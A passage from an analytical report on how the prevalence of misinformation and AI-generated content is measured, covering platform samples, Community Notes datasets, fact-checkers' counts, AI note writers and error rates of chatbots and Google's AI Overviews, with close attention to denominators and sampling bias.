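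For TikTok, ordinary sampling error gave an interval of 17.9% to 22.6%, and redrawing the terms widened it to between 12.6% and 25.5%. For X, the interval grew from 7.3–10.4% to 5.9–14.0%. The effect was larger within single countries. On French TikTok, prevalence was 43%, with an interval of 23% to 53% once the terms varied. Disagreement between fact-checkers had less effect, moving some estimates up by a point or two but adding little to the width of the intervals.

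The published interval for TikTok in October, 22.6% to 27.5%, accounts for sample size and disagreement between fact-checkers but not for the choice of terms. If that choice adds as much uncertainty as it did in spring, the interval should run from roughly 18% to 32%. Even the wider interval doesn't account for bias in the list itself, because redrawing terms from a list that is half loaded produces more lists that are about half loaded. The test therefore can't show how the results would differ with a neutral list. Amarasinghe and colleagues could run it only for TikTok, YouTube and X, because they had no records of which term found which post on Facebook and Instagram.

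The rise on TikTok from 20% to 25% needs similar caution. The project used the same search terms in both periods, so errors from the list should partly cancel out in the comparison. But TikTok and YouTube gave the researchers access to their research interfaces in time for the October collection, and the researchers added posts from these interfaces to those from ordinary searches. TikTok and YouTube are also the only two platforms where Science Feedback found a clear increase. More false content may have reached viewers, or the new source may have supplied a different mix of posts.

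The choice of formula greatly affects the measured prevalence. When Amarasinghe and colleagues divided by all the posts the fact-checkers had reviewed, including irrelevant and borderline ones, TikTok's spring prevalence was 11.2% instead of 20.1%. In the October data, adding borderline and abusive posts to both the numerator and the denominator raises TikTok's figure from 25% to 43%. Science Feedback calls this wider group "problematic" content, and the 43% includes insults and spam as well as misinformation.

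The rates also differed widely between countries. In October, misinformation made up about 39% of rated TikTok posts in France and 17% in Spain. Each country had its own fact-checking team, so some of the difference could come from how strictly each team judged posts.

The filtering step is another source of error. The project collected about 1.46 million posts from X, or 364,000 per language, but passed only 20,000 per language to the filter. If each post was equally likely to be chosen, as the description "random sample" suggests, about 19 in 20 of the most viewed posts on X were dropped before the weighting by views began. This shouldn't bias the estimate up or down, but it adds noise that the published interval doesn't include.

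### What counts as AI in these figures

The fact-checkers looked for AI-generated images and video by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text, so a false post on X written by a chatbot counts as misinformation but not as AI-generated. This probably explains part of the gap between X at 4.4% and TikTok at 24%, and it means the X figure is a minimum. The fact-checkers will also have missed some AI videos realistic enough to pass as real, and these may be the most deceptive ones. Community Notes offer another way to estimate AI's share of misleading posts on X.

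A post counted if it included any AI-generated images or video. For example, the 24% includes a post in which someone reads out a false cancer cure in their own voice over an AI-generated picture of a lemon, though a stock photo would have worked just as well. The 24% is therefore the share of misinformation that used AI visuals, which is larger than the share that would disappear if nobody had AI tools.

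The fact-checkers also looked for AI only in posts they had already judged to be misinformation. SIMODS therefore has no AI share for credible posts, so it can't be used to tell whether AI videos are more likely than others to be false.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, an audit of TikTok and Instagram by the non-profit AI Forensics, allows a rough guess. In June 2025 its researchers opened new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland and examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, including #health, #history and #trump. About 25% of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. If the same were true of the rated TikTok posts in SIMODS, 6 out of every 25 AI posts (24%) would be misinformation, compared with 25% of all posts. AI videos would then be about as likely to mislead as other videos on the same topics.

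The two sets of posts differ in date, countries and selection method, so this is only a plausibility check. AI Forensics also picked some hashtags because AI images on those subjects had already gone viral, which probably raised its 25% figure.

Much of the content AI Forensics found was not meant to deceive. Under the hashtags for Trump and Zelensky, most of the AI content was satire, such as politicians shown as toddlers. But a harmless video can become misinformation when someone reposts it as real. One YouTube channel that specialises in AI explosions published a clip with a clear disclosure, and TikTok users later shared it as real footage from Iran.

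### Data that the platforms did not provide

Most of these problems would disappear if platforms shared data, and European law already requires some sharing. Under Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data for studying risks to society, such as harm to public debate.

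The project asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language in December 2024 and again in October 2025. Only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube allowed searches through their research interfaces, which can't produce a random sample. X refused in January 2025, saying the project did not meet the law's requirements. The researchers appealed and later applied again, but X had not replied by February 2026. They collected X posts with a commercial scraping tool instead.

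For Facebook and Instagram, the researchers used the Meta Content Library, a search tool Meta provides for research. It let them download posts only from larger accounts: Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers, verified Facebook profiles with at least 25,000, and Instagram accounts that were verified or had at least 25,000 followers. The results for these platforms therefore include almost no posts by ordinary users. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether including them would raise or lower the 15% figure for Facebook.

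In January 2026 the project also used a separate part of Article 40 to request non-public data on which accounts earn money from the platforms. None of the six platforms had responded when Science Feedback published its results.

To find what share of all viewing goes to misinformation, researchers need a random sample of views rather than of posts, and it must include views of unrelated videos, such as those about cooking or football. Public view counts are a weak substitute because each platform counts views differently and the totals include viewers in other countries. A Spanish-language video, for example, may get most of its views from Latin America.

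### Feeds shown to new accounts

Researchers who can't get data from a platform can open an account and record what the feed shows them, without using search terms. Kapwing did this in the test that found 59% AI slop on TikTok in May 2026.

That figure is far above the 25% that AI Forensics found in search results, but the two studies differ in several ways. Kapwing ran its test almost a year later, after AI video generators had become much better and cheaper. Its definition is broader in that it includes compilations with AI-generated scripts and voices, but narrower in that it counts only low-quality material. Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos under popular hashtags and found AI slop in 57% of those aimed at children, 34% of health videos and 1.3% of fashion videos. The overall AI share of a feed therefore depends heavily on which subjects the platform shows new users.

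The person doing the test can also change the result. TikTok bases its recommendations partly on how long someone watches each video, and according to the research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, it often adapts to a person's interests within 200 recommendations. Kapwing's 500 videos go well beyond that point. Someone deciding whether each video is AI-generated may linger on the suspicious ones, and TikTok could treat this as interest and show more of them. AI Forensics studied search results instead of feeds for a similar reason.

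Academic audits deal with this by using many automated accounts with scripted behaviour. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), each account searched for an assigned topic, watched 25 matching videos to the end, and liked and bookmarked them. After a day's wait, the researchers recorded how its For You feed changed over 15 days. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) presents a way to clone accounts in TikTok's mobile app. The clones start with identical histories, so if researchers change one setting on one clone, a later difference between the feeds is probably due to that setting.

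These studies were designed to measure polarisation and feed controls, but their methods would also suit AI content. Researchers could clone a new account, then have one copy skip every AI video and the other watch each one to the end. If the first feed soon fell to 10% AI and the second rose to 80%, researchers could infer little from Kapwing's 59% about what established users see. If both stayed near 59%, that would be good evidence that the platform shows everyone about this much AI content.

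None of this would measure misinformation directly. Fact-checkers would still have to review the posts in an account's feed, and most AI slop makes no factual claim. An automated account also watches what its script tells it to, while a real person's exposure depends on years of likes and habits that only that person's own records contain.

### Messages and viewing histories that people donate

None of these methods work on private messaging. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, and researchers can't search it or open a test account and wait for recommendations. They have to ask users for copies of their messages, a method called data donation. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) presents a tool for this, built by Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University and Simon Chauchard of Universidad Carlos III de Madrid.

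In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella looked for AI content in WhatsApp groups in rural India. About 400 people in three villages donated material from more than 1,000 groups, over one million items in all. Garimella focused on just over 2,000 items from August to October 2023 that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times", a tag for messages forwarded through a chain of five or more chats. AI-generated items had a "minimal presence" among them and were mostly images and videos. They included propaganda and deceptive material, but also erotic videos and inspirational messages, so AI misinformation was even rarer.

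*How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) reported on a larger sample of roughly two million WhatsApp messages. During India's general election that spring, Garimella put the AI-generated share of what the researchers had seen at "maybe 1%", according to Interaksyon's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. Fact-checkers similarly said that most of the false pictures and videos they found came from simple editing or misleading captions.

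The 1% is compatible with the 24% on TikTok because Garimella's figure is a share of all the content his team saw, true and false, while the 24% is a share of misinformation alone. The 6% of rated TikTok posts is a closer comparison, though it covers only five risky topics. The Indian data are also one to two years older, and AI video improved a great deal in that time. A repeat of the Indian study in 2026 might find a much higher share.

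It makes sense to study viral messages because they reach the most people, but this could miss a campaign that used AI to write a different message for each village, since people might never forward any one of them through five chats. Volunteers may also differ from other users. Someone who runs a group full of hateful rumours has good reason not to share its messages, and 400 people in three villages can't represent a country where hundreds of millions use the app.

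Donation could also fill the largest gap in the TikTok estimate. European data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, which for TikTok users includes their viewing history. If a representative panel donated these histories, researchers could classify a random sample of the videos by topic, truth and origin, without needing search terms or public view counts. They could then replace the assumed 5% to 20% with a measured figure. They could also calculate median exposure and the share of exposure that falls on the heaviest viewers, which a sample of posts cannot provide.

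## Counting AI among posts already judged false

SIMODS collected millions of posts and needed fact-checkers in four countries. It takes much less work to start from posts that fact-checkers or users have already marked as false or misleading and measure what share of them AI made. This gives AI's share of the misinformation that somebody caught, but not the total amount of misinformation. If the total doubled and the mix stayed the same, the share wouldn't change.

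The result also depends on whether AI-made falsehoods are easier or harder to catch than others. Let p be AI's true share of all false posts, a the chance that someone catches an AI-made one, and b the chance that someone catches any other false post. Then:

AI share of caught posts = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If a and b are equal, the measured share equals p. If p is 10% and people catch AI posts at twice the rate of other false posts, the measured share is 18%; at half the rate, it is 5%. Researchers rarely know a or b, because estimating them would take a sample of the false posts that nobody caught.

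### Two counts from Community Notes

Community Notes suits this method because X publishes the notes and ratings for anyone to download. X shows a note to all users only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 91,452 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 whose notes had become visible. They used an OpenAI model to classify, from each note, whether the post contained AI-generated content. The model identified 4,577 such posts, which the paper reports as 5.06% of the total, although the correct figure is 5.0%. One row of the paper's summary statistics lists the AI share as 12%, but the average likes, reposts and views in the same table are consistent only with a share of about 5%.

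The 5% is probably too low. To check the model, three research assistants each reviewed 400 of the posts. On average, they saw AI content in 75% of the posts that the model had classed as AI-generated and in 22% of the rest. Drolsbach and Pröllochs take this as support for their labels, but posts not classed as AI-generated outnumber the others 19 to 1 in the full data, so the AI share would be about 25% if the assistants were right. That figure is also unreliable, because the assistants often disagreed with each other. The more likely reason for an undercount is that a note can correct a post without mentioning that its picture was AI-generated.

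Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, found that about 40% of the notes on AI-generated images did not explicitly mention AI. Their dataset, CONVEX, draws on notes from January 2021 to January 2026. They kept notes that called a post misleading and mentioned an image or video, then retrieved the posts. They used keywords and a Google model that can read images to sort the posts into miscaptioned (real material with a false context), edited and AI-generated. AI-generated posts made up 16.3% of 66,135 pairs of notes and image posts, and 12.8% of 86,131 pairs of notes and video posts. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 91% of the AI labels for images and 87% for videos.

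The 5% and 16% figures have different denominators, so they don't show that AI's share tripled. Drolsbach and Pröllochs divided by all posts with a visible note, including those where the false claim was in the text. CONVEX divides by notes about images or videos, whether or not the note ever became visible. Suppose 1,000 posts have notes, 50 of the notes correct an AI image, and 350 discuss an image or video of any kind. AI images account for 5% of the 1,000 and 14% of the 350, with no change in what people posted.

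CONVEX's own data can produce a much smaller number. According to the supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift*, the researchers started with 1.8 million notes that labelled a post misleading, and their keywords matched about 246,000 of these. About 14% of the pairs they then labelled were AI-generated. If the posts they could not retrieve had the same AI share, AI images and videos would account for roughly 2% of all 1.8 million notes. The keywords also tilt the video sample towards AI, because "deepfake" was one of the five words used to select notes for it.

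CONVEX's counts over time are a better guide to the trend, because the method stays the same. The dataset has 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025, though the 2023 count is lowered by X only introducing notes on images in May of that year. Increases often followed the release of new generators. For example, notes on AI images rose after OpenAI added image generation to the free version of ChatGPT in 2025, and notes on AI videos rose after OpenAI released Sora 2 and Google released Veo 3.1. But miscaptioned material still made up 60% of the image pairs and 76% of the video pairs over the whole period.

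### Likes, views and account size

Both studies found that AI-generated posts spread more than other misleading posts, but most of the difference is in likes. Chrysidis and colleagues counted a post as viral if its total likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. They then divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts, so a ratio of 1 means the category is as common among viral posts as among all posts. AI-generated content averaged 1.56 for images and 1.25 for videos, while miscaptioned content was slightly below 1 for both.

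These ratios are based on few posts. The image pairs have averaged about 2,000 a month since May 2023, so about 20 a month would be viral. Three of those would be AI-generated if AI posts were no more viral than the rest, and a ratio of 1.56 raises that to five. For videos, the ratio of 1.25 means about one extra viral post a month.

The viral score also leaves out views and depends mostly on likes. In Drolsbach and Pröllochs' data, the average misleading post had about 10,300 likes and 1,500 reposts. AI-generated posts had 49% more likes and 21% more reposts than the others, but only 8% more impressions, X's count of how often a post appeared on a screen. After the researchers adjusted for the type of media and the size and age of the account, AI-generated posts had 34% more likes and about 10% more impressions. People may be quicker to like a striking AI picture than a misleading claim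 about politics.

Impressions matter most for measuring exposure. AI-generated posts made up 5.0% of the study's posts and, with 8% more impressions each, about 5.4% of its impressions, or about 10.6 billion of nearly 200 billion. That share is close to the 4.4% SIMODS found for AI visuals in misinformation on X, although SIMODS covered four European countries at a later date.

Even the 8% may be too high. People have to notice a post before they write a note on it. The typical AI-generated image in CONVEX got its first note after 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for a miscaptioned one. If contributors are slower to suspect AI images, the ones that eventually get notes will tend to be those that had already spread widely. AI-generated posts would then look more viral than they are, because the obscure ones would be missing from the data.

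Drolsbach and Pröllochs also report in their abstract and discussion that AI misinformation tends to come from smaller accounts. The results section states the opposite, that AI-generated posts come from accounts with more followers (950,660 on average against 585,671), but the summary table assigns the two numbers the other way round. The overall average of 932,393 shows that the table is right. If AI-generated posts are 5% of the total and come from accounts averaging 585,671 followers, the overall average is about 932,400. If the groups are reversed, it is about 604,000.

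The abstract is correct to call these accounts smaller, but they still average more than half a million followers. A few very large accounts may raise that average considerably. The comparison covers only authors whose posts drew enough attention to get a visible note.

### Election tallies and fact-checkers' monthly counts

Several organisations used the same method on the 2024 elections and found low shares of AI content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its partner fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit that teaches people to evaluate news, found generative AI in about 6% of the nearly 1,000 false or misleading items it had catalogued about the US election. Meta counted only AI content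 on certain subjects but divided it by fact-checked misinformation of every kind, which explains some of the gap between the two figures. Meta also had an interest in reporting a low figure.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed political uses of AI compiled by the magazine Wired. They judged that 39 of the 78 involved no intent to deceive, and thought that content similar to the rest would have been cheap to make without AI. Because the list contained only AI cases, it can't show AI's share of election misinformation. Their findings do suggest that removing AI would have reduced deception by much less than a count of deepfakes implies. Their argument about cost is weaker for 2026, now that one account can post dozens of AI videos a day.

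Fact-checkers' more recent counts are much higher. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which coordinates a network of fact-checking organisations, publishes a monthly figure for the European Union and Norway. AI was involved in 20% of the network's fact-checks in January and March 2026, and in 253 of 1,397 (18%) in July, according to Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026). EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) gives 235 of 1,525 (15%) for September. These figures include content altered with AI. The September cases included fake videos of Ukrainians being dragged off to the front and of floods in Nepal and Tibet, and an image of Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, wearing a Palestinian flag at the United Nations.

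AI's share of the fact-checks EDMO counts can fall even when the number of AI fakes doesn't. In August 2026, a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, set off a wave of false stories. Immigration's share of fact-checks reached about 22%, and AI's share dropped. For example, if 250 of 1,400 fact-checks involve AI, the share is 18%. If fact-checkers then add 300 articles about recycled footage of migrants, it falls to 15%. The contributing organisations also change, and their number rose from 30 in July to 35 in September.

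The monthly figures don't clearly show that the US-Israeli war on Iran raised AI's share. The share was 20% in March, the first full month of the war, but the only other month at 20% was January, before the war began. By September, only 17 of the network's 1,525 fact-checks were about the war.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact suspected AI in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. Its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) describes these numbers as anecdotal rather than rigorous. The charity's *Culture & Society* page later put AI-generated false content at "nearly a quarter" of everything it checks. That figure is in a line introducing an article that appears to be O'Leary (2026), in *What's the harm?*, which came out in October 2026.

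| Source | What people had flagged | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Misinformation rated by its partner fact-checkers | 2024 election periods | Under 1% (political and social topics only) |
| News Literacy Project | Nearly 1,000 items about the US election | 2024 | About 6% |
| Drolsbach and Pröllochs | Posts on X with a visible note | January 2023 to January 2025 | 5% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Notes on X about images | 2021 to January 2026 | 16.3% |
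| Chrysidis and colleagues | Notes on X about videos | 2021 to January 2026 | 12.8% |
| EDMO | Fact-checks in the EU and Norway | September 2026 | 15% |
| Full Fact | Its own fact-checks | Around October 2026 | Nearly 25% |

The rise since 2024 is probably real, since CONVEX and Full Fact both show it within their own data. Its size is much less certain. Comparing the table's rows suggests that AI's share has grown by a factor of 15 or more, but each organisation flagged items differently, and fact-checkers choose what to check. An editor with time for one more article may well choose an AI video of a celebrity over a claim about public spending, because the video is easier to judge.

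The misinformation fact-checkers catch also varies widely in seriousness. For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026. They judged that 46 (41%) could contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest or financial loss, and that the other 66 had little or no such potential. The researchers describe the 112 pieces as a snapshot, so the 41% doesn't apply to AI misinformation in general.

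### Which posts get caught

Community Notes contributors also flag posts for reasons other than falsehood. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduces the form they fill in, which includes options for outdated information, missing context and satire that readers might take as fact. Most of these fit a broad definition of misinformation, but an AI-made joke can end up in the count because a contributor thought others might take it seriously.

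This may be why the AI posts in Drolsbach and Pröllochs' study seem less serious than the other misleading posts. About 30% were entertainment, compared with 17% of the others, and only 2% concerned health, compared with 9%. In SIMODS, however, health was the largest topic in AI-generated misinformation on TikTok and YouTube. The two studies covered different platforms, but they also found posts in different ways. An AI picture of the pope with a rainbow flag, one of the examples in CONVEX, is easy to spot and correct, whereas advice from an invented doctor may reach mostly people inclined to believe it.

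The rating stage then filters out most of what contributors flag. Earlier research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026) found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one. Many notes get too few ratings. Others don't appear because their support comes mainly from one political side, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank. The study found that 5.7% of human-written notes on politics became visible, compared with 11.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment.

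In CONVEX, raters reached a verdict on notes for 36% of posts with AI videos, against 30% of posts with miscaptioned videos. Among the notes with a verdict, they rated 81% helpful for AI videos and 71% for miscaptioned ones. On a rough calculation, keeping only the videos with helpful notes would raise AI's share from about 13% to about 17%. A study that uses only visible notes, as Drolsbach and Pröllochs' does, therefore probably overstates AI's share relative to one that uses all notes.

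*Needs More Ratings* also cites findings that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened. A late note does little for readers, but the post still enters the count. The count misses a post if interest fades before anyone writes a note, or if the author deletes it before researchers can retrieve it. Nearly 40% of the notes that matched CONVEX's keywords dropped out, mostly because the posts were gone or, for images, contained no image. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that notes roughly doubled the odds of a post being deleted, so a note that identifies a post as AI-made can lead to its deletion before researchers retrieve it.

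### AI accounts that write the notes

Since September 2025, X has let approved AI accounts write notes too, though people's ratings still determine which ones appear. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at X, report that their own AI writer produced 52% of visible notes in June, and that the daily number of visible notes had risen by 86% by September 2026. An analyst who used the number of visible notes to measure misinformation would have concluded that it nearly doubled in a year.

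AI writers also flag manipulated media more often than people do. Purnell found that they ticked "manipulated media" as a reason on 39.4% of their notes, while people ticked it on 13.3% of theirs. If those rates stayed fixed and AI went from writing none of the notes to writing half of them, the proportion with that label would rise from 13.3% to 26.4%, even if the posts on X didn't change. The label covers edited media as well as AI-generated media, and AI writers tick more boxes in general, so the effect on AI's measured share would probably be smaller.

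This has little effect on the two existing studies. Drolsbach and Pröllochs' data end before any AI writer joined. CONVEX's data end in January 2026, and in December 2025 AI accounts wrote 5.6% of notes. At the rates above, that would add about 1.5 percentage points to the proportion labelled as manipulated media. The effect would matter a great deal if CONVEX were extended through 2026, and the researchers designed it to be updated in this way.

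Counting only human-written notes would not fully solve the problem. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a visible note had notes only from AI writers. Some of those posts would never have received a human note, but on others a person may have seen the AI's note and decided not to write one. Purnell found that people wrote about as many notes in early 2026 as in late 2025, which suggests that, at least until March, AI notes added to human notes more than they replaced them.

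The way AI writers choose posts also introduces bias. X gives them posts that users have asked about, which tend to be widely seen. X's own writer then uses a model trained on past notes to predict which posts will get a helpful note, and it skips most of the others. It also deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail. This saves volunteers time, but it steers notes towards the kinds of post that have received helpful notes before, including AI videos.

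Contributors increasingly cite chatbots as evidence that an image is fake, which could also push AI's measured share down. In CONVEX, they cite X's own Grok most often. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six AI systems on about 21,700 of the dataset's images, half of them AI-generated. Grok caught 52% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 21% of the real ones. All six systems caught a smaller proportion of AI images from late 2025 than from early 2023, with one specialised detector falling from 75% to 39%. If contributors rely on tools like these, they will miss more AI images as generators improve, and AI's share of flagged posts could fall while its share of all false posts rises.

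## Measuring false answers from chatbots and AI search summaries

When a chatbot gives someone a false answer, there is no public post for researchers to sample or other users to flag. A browsing panel logs only a visit to the chatbot's address. AI search summaries, the short answers that search engines place above their links, cause the same problem because the log shows an ordinary search and the person may never open a website that a domain list could classify. To estimate how many false answers people see, researchers have to combine how many questions people ask with how often the answers are false.

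### How many people get answers from AI

In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots and 24% used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. Of all adults, 42% used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. About 60% of adults said they read AI summaries, and another 10% weren't sure.

The trace data are older. In *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. That month, 58% ran at least one search that produced an AI summary, and 13% visited the website of a chatbot or other generative AI tool. The 13% understates chatbot use because the records leave out apps. The 58% is inexact because the records held only the addresses of search pages. The researchers fetched those pages again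 in April to check for summaries, and Google may have added or removed some in the meantime.

A Reuters Institute survey of 48 countries, cited by the European Broadcasting Union, found that 7% of people got news from an AI assistant each week in 2025, as did 15% of those under 25.

The best evidence on elections comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of the 1,024 who used chatbots, 32% had used them to research current affairs or political issues, or 13% of all respondents. This category covered all UK current affairs, much of which has no bearing on how someone votes, although the institute's summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, describes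 the information as "directly relevant to their electoral choice". On a separate question, 9% named chatbots as a source of political information, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media.

### From questions asked to false answers seen

The basic estimate has three factors:

false answers = questions asked × share that seek facts × error rate

People often ask chatbots for things other than facts, such as a poem or help with an email. *WildClaims* (2025) analysed 3,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and estimated that 18% to 51%, depending on the method, contained factual assertions that needed checking. This includes facts that users didn't ask for, so the share of people who asked for facts is slightly lower.

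OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the share of answers with at least one major false claim in real ChatGPT traffic with web access switched on. The share was 4.8% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 22.0% for o3, an older reasoning model.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 20 questions a week. The table shows how many answers with a major false claim they would get.

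| Share of questions that seek facts | Error rate of 4.8% | Error rate of 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.17 a week | 0.79 a week |
| 51% | 0.49 a week | 2.2 a week |

The lowest estimate is about one false answer every six weeks, and the highest is 13 times as many. This range assumes that the error rate applies only to factual answers. OpenAI's chart shows an average of about six to eight correct claims per answer, which suggests that it covers mostly factual material. If it covers answers of every kind, the error rate already accounts for the share of questions that seek facts, and the calculation should leave that share out. The person would then get between one and 4.4 false answers a week.

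The definition of an error matters just as much. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, 4.5% of individual claims were wrong. With 7.2 correct claims per answer, that is about one wrong claim for every three answers, but only one answer in 21 had a major one. Counting every wrong claim could give a rate several times higher than counting only answers with a major error.

OpenAI also decided what counted as "major". Only companies have a full record of what people ask their chatbots, and outsiders can rarely check how the companies test them. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document describing the model's tests, did not always properly explain how the company ran them.

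### Why most audits can't supply the error rate

Outside researchers usually write or select the questions themselves. The largest such audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC. Public broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

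The study found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. People usually quote this figure, but the largest category was sourcing, at 31%, which includes answers that gave no source or cited a page that did not support the claim. The better figure for misinformation is 20%, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader.

The organisers started with questions that audiences had typed into search engines, then kept the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered. This favours big stories, which have plenty of reliable reporting. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to keep AI assistants away from their articles. Both choices probably made the answers better than usual. But each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and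 it may have caused some of the sourcing problems.

The audit also gives every question equal weight. Not counting sourcing problems, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. With equal weight, the average is 28.5%. If nine people ask about the World Cup for every one who asks about the trade war, about 13% of the people asking get an answer with a significant problem.

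NewsGuard makes its tests deliberately harder by checking whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already spreading. In January 2026 it tested 11 chatbots on 10 such claims, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time, according to *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The rate was 35% in August 2025 and 18% a year earlier, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

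Some of that earlier rise may come from chatbots answering more often. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that AI companies had updated their chatbots to answer prompts they previously declined. Suppose a chatbot declines 30 of 100 prompts, repeats a falsehood in 18 and corrects it in 52. If it then answers all 100 with the same accuracy, it repeats a falsehood in about 26.

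NewsGuard's rate applies only to questions about false claims, and most questions have nothing to do with one. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 questions concern a false claim that is going around, and chatbots repeat it 28% of the time. That produces about three false answers. If 5% of the answers to the other 9,990 questions are wrong, that adds about 500. Applying the 28% to all 10,000 questions would give 2,800 false answers, more than five times the true number.

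Multiplying the rate of false answers by the number of people who asked about a hoax gives an estimate of how many saw it repeated. If 50,000 people asked chatbots about a hoax and 28% of the answers repeated it, about 14,000 people would have seen it confirmed. AI companies could count those questions, but NewsGuard can't.

*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a widely read New York Times article, made the multiplication error with the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. For the article, a start-up called Oumi tested the summaries on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They were 85% accurate in October 2025 and 91% accurate in February 2026. The article multiplied the remaining 9% by Google's five trillion searches a year and concluded that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

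The arithmetic is correct, since five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour and 9% of that is 51 million. But the estimate assumes that every search produces a summary and is as hard as a benchmark question. Two of the benchmark questions were about the year Bob Marley's house became a museum and the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered a hall of fame. Google objected that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". If only 13.7% of searches produce a summary, as a study of trending searches found, the total falls to about seven million an hour, before any correction for question difficulty.

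### Audits that start from real questions

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is based on 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI summary for 13.7% of all the searches, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 7.5% of those about politics. The researchers used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the pages Google cited for it. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims and gave conflicting information on 1.4%. For another 7.0%, the researchers could not find the claim in the text they retrieved.

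The 2.7% is the share of claims that were contradicted, and each summary had about 13 claims. If no summary had more than one contradicted claim, about 35% of the summaries would contain one. Errors probably cluster in some summaries, so the true share is likely lower, but it could still be many times 2.7%. The 2.7% rate therefore can't be used directly in a formula that counts answers.

The researchers also compared the summaries with the pages they cited, which does not establish whether the claims were true. Some claims that the researchers could not find may have come from YouTube or Facebook, which are among Google's most cited sites but which they did not check. A summary can also faithfully repeat a page that is wrong. In Oumi's results, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56% even as the summaries became more accurate.

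Support was much weaker for medical questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 AI Overviews and estimated that their sources supported only 57% of the cited statements (interval 45% to 69%). The different questions and the different checking method could both explain the gap. Xu and colleagues' trending searches provide little evidence on health, because half were about sport and only 74 of the resulting summaries were about health.

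Two smaller studies used records of real conversations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations, meaning content that the model made up or got wrong, in 163 of 400 conversations (41%). The rate reached 60% for mathematics and for questions about dates. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations. The chatbot made factual claims in 12 of them, and nine of those 12 had at least one error. With so few cases, the true error rate for conversations with factual claims could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Many of the errors were small, such as a slightly wrong number, but others were invented book titles credited to real authors.

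| Source | Where the questions came from | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Popular news questions that broadcasters had covered | Answers with a significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| NewsGuard | False claims already spreading | Answers that repeated the claim | Over 28% |
| The New York Times | A benchmark of short factual questions | Wrong AI Overviews, February 2026 | 9% |
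| Xu and colleagues | Trending US searches | Claims that a cited page contradicted | 2.7% |
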